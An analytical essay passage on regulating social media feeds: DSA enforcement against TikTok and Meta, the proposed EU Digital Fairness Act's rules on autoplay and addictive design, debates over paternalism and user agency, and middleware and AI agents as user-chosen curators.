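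TikTok could collect better evidence without much difficulty. It could withhold the safeguard from a random group and measure, with and without it, what share of people who finish one diet video see at least 40 more that evening. If the share were 8% without the safeguard and 6% with it, TikTok could say that the safeguard prevents a quarter of these runs, and the Commission could ask about the rest. There would be ethical limits on such a test, particularly with minors, but firms routinely test features that might increase viewing.

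One sensible reason for letting firms assess themselves is that they have the data. Regulators can also hold firms to what they report. According to Martin, the Commission relied partly on the fact that TikTok had identified some of these problems itself and then failed to analyse them properly. However, a firm whose candid report is used against it may write a vaguer one the next year. A firm can also report a risk every year without reducing it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) stated that the risk from scam advertisements had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments.

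The Commission can demand internal documents and data in addition to these reports, and it did so in both addictive-design investigations. Researchers and users mostly have to rely on what the firms publish.

### An undefined standard and slow decisions

A post on Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, welcomed the Commission's February finding as a possible "game-changer" for users' well-being. Julian Morgan's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), on the same site, agreed that platforms' designs can do serious harm but argued that the Commission's findings have a weak legal basis.

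Morgan starts from the principle that an authority may punish someone only under a rule clear enough for them to foresee how it applies. The DSA does not define "systemic risk" precisely or "addictive design" at all, and it never mentions infinite scroll or autoplay. A firm required to reduce risks to mental well-being could hardly have known that it had to switch off autoplay by default. The EU's General Court did little to clarify the standard in a 2025 case about Amazon. It treated systemic risk as large-scale risk to society and declined to borrow the measurable criteria that financial regulators use.

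The drafters did give firms some warning. The Act's preamble mentions interfaces that may cause addictive behaviour, and Article 35 lists changes to recommender systems among the possible measures. Morgan's objection applies more to the changes the Commission wants than to the failures to assess risk that it alleges. A firm might reasonably say that nobody told it to disable infinite scroll. It would have more trouble explaining why its study of risks to children left out how long they use the app at night. If the courts accepted that distinction, the Commission could win on Article 34 and still lose its power to require a particular design.

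Enforcement is also slow. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act, against X, about 17 months after the corresponding preliminary findings. At that pace, it would decide the February case against TikTok in July 2027, the case against Meta in December 2027 and the case about rabbit holes in April 2028, and appeals could add years. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in May 2024, so someone who was 13 then would be at least 16 by the decision.

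Pressure from the Trump administration, which opposes European rules on American technology firms, may be part of the explanation. Fabbri doubts that it is sufficient, because the Commission has fined Apple and Meta heavily under another law, the Digital Markets Act. He suggests that the Commission also lacks technical knowledge about recommenders. The Amsterdam court was quicker partly because it had an easier question, since anyone can close Instagram, open it again and see which feed appears. To decide whether TikTok has done enough about rabbit holes, an official has to know how often they happen, whom they harm and what else TikTok could have done.

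A firm can shorten the process by offering binding commitments to change its service, and it avoids a fine if the Commission accepts them. Morgan thinks the preliminary findings are mainly a way to open such a negotiation. Users might then get a better feed years before a court could order one. But the bargaining is mostly private, so outsiders would not learn which changes the Commission asked for and then gave up. Fabbri, who studied how the Commission came to open its case against X, makes a similar complaint about that earlier stage. The process is some way from the public deliberation that Helberger and colleagues proposed.

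Morgan proposes that the Commission use its power under Article 35 to publish guidelines on particular risks, after public consultation. Its existing guidelines on protecting minors, published under another article, already address the design of recommender systems. Guidelines on rabbit holes could specify how platforms must measure repeated exposure and which results they must publish, while letting them decide how to reduce that exposure. TikTok would know what the Commission expects, and researchers could compare TikTok's figures with those from their own test accounts.

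## Off switch or off by default: the proposed Digital Fairness Act

An app can have the same autoplay switch whether autoplay is on or off by default, but the default determines who has to act, and so who carries the responsibility in practice. If autoplay is on, a user who does not want it has to learn that the setting exists, find it and change it. If it is off, the firm has to persuade the user to turn it on.

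On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), a consumer protection law that would let adults turn off features such as autoplay but allow firms to leave them on by default. Digital rights campaigners say this puts too much of the burden on users, while industry groups say the law is unnecessary or rests on weak evidence. The proposal is not yet binding on firms.

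### Whom a default helps

Suppose 100 people would prefer autoplay off. If it is on by default and a fifth of them use the off switch, 80 still have it on. If it is off by default, all 100 get what they prefer without doing anything. These numbers are invented, and a fifth is probably too high, since at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's break reminder, which they had to switch on themselves.

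Other people like autoplay, and if it is off by default, they are the ones who have to change the setting. The table adds 100 of these people and shows how many people in each group get the setting they prefer.

| | On by default, a fifth of those who dislike it turn it off | Off by default, a fifth of those who like it turn it on | Off by default, 60% of those who like it turn it on |
|---|---|---|---|
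| 100 people who prefer it off | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 people who prefer it on | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Total out of 200 | 120 | 120 | 160 |

If both groups are equally slow to change settings, the better default is the one that suits the larger group. But a firm that earns more from longer sessions has much more reason to tell people how to turn autoplay on than how to turn it off, so the last column is more realistic than the middle one. At the rates in the last column, off by default satisfies more people whenever more than a third of users prefer autoplay off.

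Counting people this way treats every mistake as equally bad. Having to tap the screen between videos is a smaller harm than losing two hours of sleep because you meant to stop at eleven and were still watching at one. But the firm's prompts might wear down some of the people who wanted autoplay off into turning it on, and then fewer than 100 of them would avoid it.

### What the Commission proposed

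The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) has two parts. The first would turn the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices, a directive from 2005, into a regulation. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so one text would replace the 27 national versions that countries had to write to implement the directive. The second part would add rules on subjects that were not foreseen in 2005, including deceptive design, influencer marketing and addictive design.

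Under Article 3(3) of the proposal, continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", even if the user buys nothing, as on a free video app. A firm that manipulates someone into another hour of scrolling has therefore influenced a decision that consumer law protects. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this provision as a clarification of how lawyers had come to interpret the old directive.

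Article 10 would forbid traders from running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would apply to every trader with an online interface, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out. The similar ban in the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers only online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers.

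An annex lists ten deceptive designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. They include fake notifications, needlessly complicated ways to refuse something, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A regulator could act against a design on the list without first showing that it was likely to mislead anyone. The Commission itself could add designs to the list. According to the blog, lawyers will probably ask whether such an important decision should be left to the legislature.

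Article 17 recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, "streaks" that reward people for coming back every day, and some interactions with AI can encourage compulsive or excessive use. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the article would require services to let people switch off features that are designed to have this effect, or that could reasonably be foreseen to have it. A firm could not avoid this duty by saying that it never meant to encourage such use. The Commission's announcement, as summarised in *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (EUbusiness, 2026), mentions compulsive "spending", but autoplay and scrolling can take up people's time without costing them money.

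Article 17 would let the woman with the diet videos stop TikTok from starting the next video automatically and make her feed end somewhere. But none of the features just listed determines which video comes next, so her feed could keep filling with diet videos, perhaps more slowly. The DSA's duties on ranking are more relevant to which videos she sees.

Article 29 bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. If a firm provides an autoplay switch but puts it four menus deep and turns autoplay back on after every update, a regulator could treat the hiding and resetting as circumvention. The DSA has no equally plain rule for such cases. In the Dutch lawsuit over Instagram and Facebook, the Amsterdam court had to infer that a user's choice of feed should last.

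Article 5(3) changes who counts as vulnerable. When a firm targets particularly vulnerable people, authorities can judge the practice by its effect on those people instead of on an average consumer. Where the 2005 directive lists infirmity, age and credulity, the proposal refers to disability, age, credulity, or a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

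Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances. It brings the law closer to the theory of digital vulnerability, under which anybody can be vulnerable at times. But the words "of such gravity" set a high threshold. A woman relapsing into an eating disorder would probably meet it, while someone who is tired and lonely might not. Yet Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, counts exhaustion and loneliness among the states that can change how people respond to commercial pressure.

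The technology trade association CCIA Europe objects that the definition is too broad. It argues that firms might have to monitor people's behaviour and process sensitive data to find out who is in distress (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). The articles on personalised advertising and pricing partly answer this by stating that traders need not process extra data to identify vulnerable people. The objection is also weaker for a platform that already records every video a person finishes than for a small shop that knows only what its customers bought.

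In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a firm up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In cross-border cases handled by national authorities, countries must set a maximum fine of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. A firm with a turnover of €100 billion worldwide and €5 billion in those countries could face a Commission fine of up to €6 billion, while a national maximum could be as low as €200 million. *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) attributes the 6% fines to a separate reform of consumer enforcement, which would also give the Commission its power to investigate. The Commission could therefore impose these fines under the Act only if lawmakers pass both the Act and the reform.

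### Stricter rules for children

The Commission was more willing to use defaults and bans to protect children. Virtual currencies in games would be off for minors until a parent approved them. The DFA would also ban selling loot boxes, which contain random prizes, to under-18s. It would forbid advertising based on profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the viewer is a minor.

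These rules are mostly about money and advertising. The EU KIDS Act, proposed by the Commission in September 2026, also deals with addictive design, but only to protect children. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that it is a separate regulation that adds to Article 28 of the DSA, which already requires platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In its guidelines on Article 28, the Commission recommends making minors' accounts private by default and adapting recommender systems to reduce exposure to harmful content.

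Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the KIDS Act and the DFA are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, which create legal duties. Unlike the DFA, the KIDS Act protects people because of their age, so firms need a way to tell who is a child. The DFA leaves age checks to the KIDS Act. A rule that switched autoplay off for everyone would protect children without anyone having to prove their age.

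Rules for minors also stop protecting people when they turn 18. Parnell and colleagues interviewed people aged 18 to 25 about TikTok and eating disorders. At that age, they would have had to rely on the DFA's off switch and whatever the DSA required of TikTok.

### Why the Commission stopped at an off switch

The Commission considered requiring firms to disable attention-maximising features by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital rights network EDRi, writes that the Commission rejected the idea in its impact assessment, partly over concerns that it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

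The concern about consumers' experience is reasonable, because some people like autoplay and would be annoyed to lose it. The Commission could measure how many such people there are and how hard they would find it to turn autoplay back on. The concern about business models is harder to defend in a consumer protection law. If a firm loses revenue because people who never wanted autoplay stop watching, the loss shows that the default was against their interests. The lost revenue could still affect users indirectly, since advertising pays for services that many of them value.

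The Commission's better argument for requiring only an off switch is that the DFA would apply to every trader, including a small language-learning app that uses streaks to get people to practise. When the Commission told Meta in July that autoplay and infinite scroll should be off by default, it was using the DSA's rules for very large platforms, after a long investigation. Imposing the same default on thousands of small apps that nobody has investigated may be disproportionate. But lawmakers could solve this with a size threshold, as they did in the DSA, so the argument does not justify requiring only an off switch for the largest feeds.

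Nine months before the proposal, EDRi called for fairness "by design and by default" in *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026). In its announcement, the Commission promises only "fairness by design", with an option to turn addictive features off. In the German analysis *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* ("Five reasons why the Digital Fairness Act is a slacker law"), Meineck (2026) likewise complains that the DFA is too soft on addictive mechanisms.

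Firms would also have an incentive to make the switch unappealing. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. An off switch does not change those business models, so the ban on circumvention is almost as important as the switch.

The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time, or about €30 for each of the EU's 450 million consumers. The estimate covers everything from subscription traps to hidden fees, so it doesn't show how much of that harm the off switch would prevent, or how much more an off-by-default rule would prevent. It also leaves out firms' compliance costs and lost revenue, which would have to be subtracted to find the net benefit. Retailers' associations have asked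 lawmakers to avoid unnecessary burdens on businesses that already comply, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's public consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. This is some evidence that people who worry about these features want a stronger rule, but it does not show that a majority of all respondents did. Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* reported that 72% of respondents wanted new binding rules. If about the same share supported action on addictive design, those who chose opt-in would be about 42% of all respondents. Respondents also chose to take part, and people who are content with autoplay have little reason to do so.

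### Cookie banners

Domínguez de Olazábal warns that the off switch could repeat the experience of cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask website visitors for permission to track them. Companies turned consent into "an obstacle course", people got fed up, and opponents of privacy law used this public frustration as an argument for weakening it. In *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, Ströbele Romero (2026) also thinks one of the DFA's rules could become the new cookie banner in practice.

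The comparison with cookie banners is a good warning about inconvenient controls, but it does not clearly favour off by default. EU law generally requires consent before a website uses tracking cookies, so they are already supposed to be off by default, and companies use banners to ask visitors to accept them. If the law switched autoplay off by default, apps would have a reason to greet users with a request to turn it on, which would resemble a cookie banner more than a switch in a settings menu does.

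Consent failed to protect people largely because companies could keep asking and could make refusing harder than accepting. The DFA's blacklist would ban both tactics. An app could ask once whether someone wanted autoplay and would then have to accept the answer. People also use far fewer feeds than websites, so they would see fewer requests. Default-off settings might therefore work much better for autoplay than they did for cookies, but only if authorities enforced the blacklist.

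Alexandre Roure of CCIA Europe complained that the ban on repeated prompts could also block useful reminders, such as prompts to check a security warning or turn on multi-factor authentication. Lawmakers could exempt security reminders, but they would need to define them narrowly enough that platforms could not use "review your settings" prompts to promote autoplay.

### Whether "addictive" is the right word

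The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, rejects "addictive design" as a category. In a statement it published (ITIF 2026), Patrick Grady, its head of European tech, called the category "made-up" and accused officials of "legislating on vibes". He argued that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, according to the EU's own research; that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction; and that defining them by "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also cover books and television.

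The first point is a fair objection to the name, because "addictive" suggests a medical condition, and watching too many videos does not mean a teenager has one. The second matters less than it seems, because Article 17 does not depend on anyone being ill. A law can require an off switch because people want to decide when to stop, just as it can require a cancel button for subscriptions without showing that subscriptions are addictive. But a ban on infinite scroll for adults would be hard to justify by convenience alone.

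Grady's third point is the most useful to lawmakers. A good novel keeps people up at night, and nobody wants its publisher to supply an off switch. One difference is that a reader has to turn the page, whereas autoplay continues until the viewer stops it. But that doesn't distinguish autoplay from television, which also continues by itself, and it doesn't apply to streaks, which make people want to come back. Lawmakers need a standard for "excessive", such as use that people did not intend and later regret.

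Suppose autoplay raises average viewing from 60 to 80 minutes a day. The feature is merely engaging if people are as glad of the last 20 minutes as of the first 60, but there is a reason to regulate it if most of them had meant to stop at 60 and wish they had. Firms could use surveys to find out which is the case. Regulators would still have to decide how many regretful users make a feature "excessive", and the threshold should be clear enough for a firm to know in advance whether it needs an off switch.

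### Overlap with the DSA

Apple, Google and TikTok told the consultation that the EU already has the laws it needs, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. CCIA Europe adds that different authorities would supervise similar practices under different laws, and that the Commission should first enforce the rules it has.

A large platform that misled people through its interface could be subject to the DSA, the DFA and data protection law at the same time. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that consumer law often prohibits deceptive design already, but points out that firms still use it, partly because regulators have to make complex legal assessments to prove that a design is unfair. A blacklist would make their work easier. The DFA would also cover shops and games that are not online platforms, which the DSA's ban leaves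 out.

She raises a harder question about how the articles fit together. A regulator might consider a particular form of autoplay manipulative under Article 10, and the firm could reply that Article 17 deals with autoplay and that it has supplied the switch. Unless lawmakers state that supplying a switch is no defence under Article 10, Article 17 could reduce the protection it was meant to add.

Sibony and colleagues consider the proposed law's title a misnomer because it would replace the whole 2005 directive and so govern shops and doorstep sellers as well as apps. They also want the Commission to be able to update the blacklist for offline practices, not just digital ones. German researchers judged the proposal an important adaptation to changing digital markets, provided that authorities enforce it consistently (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026, in *Digitalregeln*).

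### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts and could be tested. A large platform could turn autoplay off for a random tenth of its adult users, show them once how to turn it on, and ask everyone two months later whether they were glad of the time they had spent on the platform. If those without autoplay were just as satisfied and slept more, the Commission's worry about consumers' experience would look exaggerated. If many were annoyed and few slept better, EDRi's case would be weaker.

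EDRi and ITIF could accept all the numbers from such a trial and still disagree about values. One might think it acceptable to inconvenience three willing viewers to help one who wants to stop, while the other might think it wrong to inconvenience even one. They could also disagree about whether a firm's lost revenue should count, and about whether the firm must justify leaving a feature on or the regulator must justify turning it off. Whether an off switch protects a firm from a charge of manipulation is a legal question, which lawmakers can settle by drafting the text more clearly.

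The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must now negotiate the text. Neither had taken a position when the Commission published it. They could replace the off switch with off by default, restrict the stricter rule to large platforms, or drop Article 17. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes as short given how many firms would have to redesign their websites and apps.

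## Whether protection takes agency away, and what remains for users

One of the 19 people who tried Wu and colleagues' mock-up of TikTok compared users to children, and platforms and policymakers to adults who should guide the children towards safer experiences and decide what to show them. Wu and colleagues doubted this approach because treating users as children might take away their agency, even if platforms decided responsibly and users got better feeds. But leaving every decision to users could overwhelm them. Wu and colleagues call for a middle ground but don't specify what it would be.

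Whether protection takes agency away depends on the kind of protection, because some measures remove choices people had and others add new ones.

### Deciding for people and helping them decide

A lawmaker can decide for people by removing an option, shape their choices through measures such as nudges, which leave every option open, or remove obstacles to choices that people are already trying to make. Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for that person's own good, so the charge of paternalism is strongest against removing options and weakest against removing obstacles.

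| Measure | Example | Effect on an adult user | Kind of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a feature | No app may offer autoplay | She cannot have autoplay even if she wants it | Deciding for her |
| Changed default | Autoplay starts off, and one tap turns it on | She can have it either way | Shaping her choice |
| Working control | "Not Interested" is on the main screen and removes the topic | She can get a feed that she could not get before | Removing an obstacle |
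| Rule against deception | No app may send fake notifications | She chooses with fewer false beliefs | Removing an obstacle |

Small details can change which row a measure belongs in. If autoplay is off by default and the switch is four menus deep, the default works almost like a ban for people who never find the switch. Under Meta's settlement with the American states, only a parent can lift the default time limit, so adults make that decision for teenagers.

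Regulating defaults is also less paternalistic than it looks. Autoplay has to start either on or off, so the firm's setting already influences users, and a regulator that changes it replaces the firm's influence with its own. The regulator could still be wrong about what most people prefer, and unlike the firm, it wouldn't lose customers as a result.

Some people want to be restricted. The woman with the diet videos might ask TikTok to keep them out of her feed for six months, and to refuse if she asks for them back before then. The lock would override what she wants at that moment, but she chose it. A law that imposed the same lock on everyone would need a different justification.

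Duties that users cannot waive are a harder case. In *The Case Against Idealising Control*, Hartzog (2019) calls the control people get online "illusory, overwhelming, and myopic" and recommends such duties, including care and loyalty. A user could then no longer accept disloyal treatment in return for a free app, and few people would miss that option. But a firm could interpret loyalty as permission to decide what is good for the user, and so treat her like a child. If loyalty instead means that the firm may not use her data against her stated wishes, the duty protects her choices.

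### Three imagined feeds

Suppose the woman can use one of three feeds. Wise editors run the first, which has no controls, and they notice the drift into diet videos before she does. The second has fifty working sliders. The third starts with the newest posts from accounts she follows. It has a few controls, such as "less of this topic" and "none of this topic", and she can see their effect within ten posts.

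She might well enjoy the first feed most, but she can't influence it. If the editors mistake her interest in weightlifting for a symptom of her illness, she has no way to correct them.

In theory, the second feed gives her the most influence. If each of its fifty sliders has five positions, there are about 9 × 10³⁴ possible combinations. But she would struggle to learn what each slider does. In the earlier example, she needed four months to detect one small change in her feed. At that rate, testing the sliders one at a time would take more than 16 years. Wu and colleagues also cite research in which extra controls stopped adding to people's sense of control, or frustrated people so much that fewer used the controls.

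The third feed offers far fewer combinations of settings, but she can learn in an evening what each control does. She will probably get closer to the feed she wants than she would with fifty sliders.

Which of them best serves agency depends on the definition. If agency is only the ability to influence content, the feed with fifty sliders is best, at least for a patient user. If it also includes understanding and evaluating what the system does, the third feed is best for most people. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) uses a narrower idea, attentional agency, which means directing one's attention deliberately and for reasons. By that standard, the number of controls matters less than whether she gets a chance to stop and think. Even the first feed could do fairly well if the editors gave it an endpoint.

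Someone who picks the first feed because he trusts its editors keeps his autonomy, even if the feed has no controls. The woman's problem with it is that she did not choose its editors and cannot replace them.

The third feed shows the newest posts first by default, which favours people who post often, even though it looks neutral. Georgetown University argues that curation is never neutral and changes with platforms' incentives and outside pressure. A default can at least be simple enough for users to predict.

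### Whether regulators would steer what people see

If no feed is neutral, a government that regulates feeds could use its power to favour some views over others. Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, note that politicians with power over platforms dislike seeing their own party's messages demoted or labelled. If an official can fine a firm 6% of its turnover, the firm may do what the official wants without being ordered to. Georgetown University gives the example of a platform that courted Donald Trump in the hope of reversing an impending ban.

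The usual reply is that lawmakers can regulate design without regulating content. One way to test a rule is to check whether it would apply in the same way if the videos were about something else. Rules that require platforms to offer an off switch for autoplay or to keep a user's choice of feed apply equally to diet videos, sermons and campaign speeches. A cap on weight-loss videos fails the test because it applies to only one subject.

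Rules on rabbit holes fall in between. They can apply to any topic, but somebody has to decide which videos count as similar and which kinds of repetition are harmful. In its November finding against TikTok, the European Commission singled out sadness, isolation and body image. There may be good reasons to worry about those subjects, but a regulator that names them has made a judgement about content and should defend it as one. In the United States, free-speech rulings also make the distinction a legal matter.

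A rule that passes the test can still affect some views more than others. When Gauthier and colleagues switched people on X to the ranked feed, some started following conservative activists. Those activists might lose followers if a law made the chronological feed the default, and they would have reason to call the law partisan. Lawmakers could answer that they would have passed the same law if the ranking had favoured the left, but this is convincing only if they gave their reasons before they knew which side would lose followers.

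### Agency that forms on the platform

Mbioh (2025), in *Beyond possessive agency*, a critique of British and European law, rejects the assumption behind all of this, that users come to a platform with wishes of their own, which the platform then respects or frustrates.

Mbioh finds a "possessive" idea of agency in the EU's data protection law, the DSA, the AI Act and the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023. On this view, agency is something inside a person, and a platform is a tool she uses, like a hammer. The laws therefore let her consent, set filters and opt out of profiling. They ban specific tricks, such as dark patterns, that would deprive her of agency she otherwise has. They give children extra protection until they "graduate" into the full agency the laws attribute to adults. The comparison of users to children rests on the same idea, since it assumes that adults have agency and children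 do not yet.

Mbioh argues instead that agency arises between the user and the system, borrowing the term "intra-action" from the theorist Karen Barad. An intra-action is a relationship that helps to make the parties what they are, whereas in an interaction two separate parties affect each other. A recommender uses patterns from billions of other people's actions to find a video that feels to the user like the one she would have picked next. Her wish to watch it comes from her and the system together.

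Suppose the woman had never thought about counting calories until her feed showed her several videos about it. A month later she searches for the subject. If TikTok then asked her what she wanted to see, she might honestly say calorie counting, and a slider would record a preference that the feed had helped create.

Mbioh overstates the power of these systems by describing the gap between what they predict and what users do as negligible. If it were, people would hardly ever skip a video. Accurate prediction is also different from control. A barista who knows a regular customer's order has not caused him to want it. The weaker claim, that feeds help form what people want, is much easier to defend. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, X's ranking had a lasting effect on whom people followed. Friends, schools and books also shape what people want, but they do not usually adjust to each person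 many times a day to sell advertising.

The legal implications are less clear, and Mbioh admits to having no definitive answers. Mbioh doubts that disclosure can solve the problem, because the effect emerges from the user and the system together, and firms have no fixed rule to publish. Mbioh worries most about people in a crisis. Someone unsure whether to keep taking antidepressants might get sound medical advice from a feed, or might end up among people who reject psychiatry altogether.

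Some practical measures would fit this view. Lawmakers could protect people according to their circumstances as well as their age, as the proposed Digital Fairness Act begins to do. Firms could ask for consent again when a feed has changed substantially, and let a user compare her feed with an unpersonalised one so that she can judge how months of recommendations have changed it. The DSA already goes further in this direction than Mbioh acknowledges, because its duties to assess and reduce risks apply whatever users choose.

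Mbioh's critique does not justify letting regulators decide, because a feed designed by a regulator would shape its users too. Nobody can find out what the woman would have wanted if she had never used a feed, so it is more useful to ask whether she can see how her feed has changed, judge the change and undo it.

### Letting the user choose a curator

A user who cannot tune a feed herself may not want TikTok or a government to do it either. In 2020 a Stanford University working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed another option, called middleware. This is third-party software that ranks or filters a platform's posts for its users.

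Hogg and colleagues imagine people subscribing to feeds from the *New York Times*, Fox News or a local church. Subscribers would not need to understand how the curation works, only to know whom they trust. *Social Media Through Middleware* (Singh, 2025) describes the aim as a marketplace for recommender algorithms on top of platforms that currently tie users to the platforms' own algorithms. The woman with the diet videos might choose a feed run by an eating-disorder charity. This would be like the first feed imagined earlier, except that she could reject the editors' choices by switching to another feed.

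Middleware also partly answers the worry about governments, because the state would not decide what anyone sees. Keller (2021) argues in *The Future of Platform Power* that middleware, unlike many other proposals for limiting platforms' power, does not violate the First Amendment. Hogg and colleagues are more cautious about laws that would force platforms to cooperate, because a platform might object to having to show its users rival services.

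Keller lists four unsolved problems: whether outsiders can process so much data remotely, how everyone gets paid, who bears the cost of curation, and what happens to privacy. The charity, for example, might have to see posts that the woman's friends meant only for her.

Platforms have also resisted middleware. According to Hogg and colleagues, a tool for sharing lists of blocked accounts stopped working after Twitter shut down the export of those lists. Facebook sued Power Ventures out of business under an American anti-hacking law for connecting to its service. The EU's Digital Markets Act gives middleware more support by requiring the largest platforms to let users, or third parties they authorise, transfer the users' data continuously and in real time.

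The social network Bluesky has let anyone build and share a feed since 2023. It now has over 45 million users and more than 100,000 of these custom feeds. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, analysed 88,302 of the feeds and interviewed 24 people who create them and two who build tools for creators. Some creators wanted to provide a useful service, such as a selection of good journalism, and others wanted to bring together a community, such as the fans of a game.

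Most custom feeds select posts by keyword, which makes them easy to understand but crude. A feed for the word "recovery" could mix posts about eating disorders, knee surgery and lost computer files. Creators find it hard to improve their feeds because they get little feedback and lack Bluesky's detailed data on how people use them. They are unpaid hobbyists, and some also pay for servers. One creator of a political feed mostly left it to run by itself. Bluesky's users have a huge choice of curators, but few of those curators have anything like TikTok's resources.

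Sylvain (2024), in *Middleware and the Illusory Promise of End-User Control*, calls the campaign for middleware laudable but mostly speculative. Sylvain argues that it relies on a disproven theory that consumers can control their online experience, and that it distracts reformers from enforceable limits on design and surveillance. This seems too harsh on middleware that lets users choose a curator they trust, because choosing a charity takes much less knowledge than adjusting fifty sliders. But it is right about people who never choose, and Hogg and colleagues themselves say that most people rarely change default settings. If 5% of users picked a new curator, the other 95% would still depend on the rules for the platform's own feed.

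### AI agents that browse for the user

An AI agent could make choosing easier still. *Lecture II* (2024), on how platforms distribute attention, describes agents based on language models that would ask a user what she wants and pick out posts that match. They would not need to monitor everyone's behaviour, and their makers could design them to serve only the user and show her no advertising. The lecture also warns that relying on such an agent would be risky, and that the platforms it might replace are the most likely to build one.

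*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) separates agents that platform companies control from "agent advocates", which users control. If TikTok's owner ran the woman's agent, the company could learn even more about her and still steer her towards longer sessions.

Suppose she has her own agent, and it checks 500 videos from her feed, 100 of them about dieting. It removes 95% of the diet videos and wrongly removes 5% of the rest. That leaves 385 videos, five of them about dieting, so the share of diet videos falls from 20% to 1.3%. But the 20 videos it removed by mistake may include some about recovery, and the agent cannot show her anything that the platform did not send.

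Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, expects people to delegate shopping more than watching, because an agent can buy a laptop for someone but can't enjoy a comedy sketch for her. It can still help filter and schedule what she watches. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) simulates a market in which the user first says what she needs, platforms compete to offer it, and her agent combines their offers into one ranked list.

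Users still need to know what they want when an agent acts for them. In Sun's example, a user asks an agent to buy a reliable laptop for work. The agent might buy the cheapest one with decent reviews and ignore preferences about weight or brand that the user never mentioned. A good agent would ask about these first. An agent that works across several platforms would also know more about the user than any one platform does, which creates a serious privacy risk.

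### Who answers for the intermediary

If a custom feed on Bluesky harms somebody, responsibility could be shared among the hobbyist who wrote its rules, another company whose tool may have run it, the platform that displayed it and the user who chose it. This is the problem of many hands again, with more parties involved than before. Zhou and colleagues observe that middleware moves the burden of accountability from platforms to the people who run these services.

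The law leaves gaps here. The DSA's strictest duties apply only to platforms with enough users in the EU. Bluesky's worldwide total is only slightly above that threshold, so the duties presumably don't apply to it, and they certainly don't apply to any single feed. In the United States, Section 230 expressly protects providers of tools that let people restrict unwanted material, but Hogg and colleagues say the scope of this protection is uncertain.

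Making hobbyists fully liable would probably close most custom feeds, but exempting everyone would leave users with unaccountable curators. If responsibility depends on capacity, a hobbyist might owe users only an honest description of what the feed selects and of any payment for including posts. The companies that host feeds can keep data secure. Bluesky's app already lets users report feeds, and Bluesky can act on those reports. It can also give creators enough data to see whether their feeds work.

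A company that supplies AI agents to millions of people can do far more. It could test whether its agents lead people into harmful patterns, as the largest platforms already have to do for their feeds. A duty of loyalty also suits an agent that users pay for, because the company does not earn more by keeping them watching. But if the company takes commission from shops or sells advertising, it has the same conflict of interest as the platforms.

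Users are responsible for choosing with reasonable care, but not for faults they couldn't have seen, just as a patient who chooses her surgeon has not agreed to careless surgery.

### What users still have to do

Even the best curator or agent needs the user to say what she wants, and to say so again when that changes. She should also think about other people, because a crash diet she reposts may appear in her friends' feeds. If she knows about a control that works, she should try it before blaming the firm for showing her too much of a harmless topic. In the light case of the earlier estimate, reviewing settings and correcting feeds took 3.4 hours a year, which seems reasonable to ask of most adults.

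It is fair to expect this of her only under certain conditions:

- The firm has shown her the control at a time when she might want it.
- The control has a lasting effect, and she can see what it did.
- Using it does not cost her something unrelated, such as access to her messages.
- She is well enough to decide, and somebody else is looking for harmful patterns in case she is not.

Even then, a user who does nothing should keep her protection against deception and serious harm, and miss out only on a feed that suits her better.

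Users may also make choices that others consider unwise. Suppose TikTok shows the woman that diet videos have grown from 5% to 20% of her feed and asks whether she wants to keep them. If she says yes and is a healthy adult, TikTok should respect her answer. It may not know whether she is ill, but it could ask her again in a month, which would interfere with her choices much less than overruling her.
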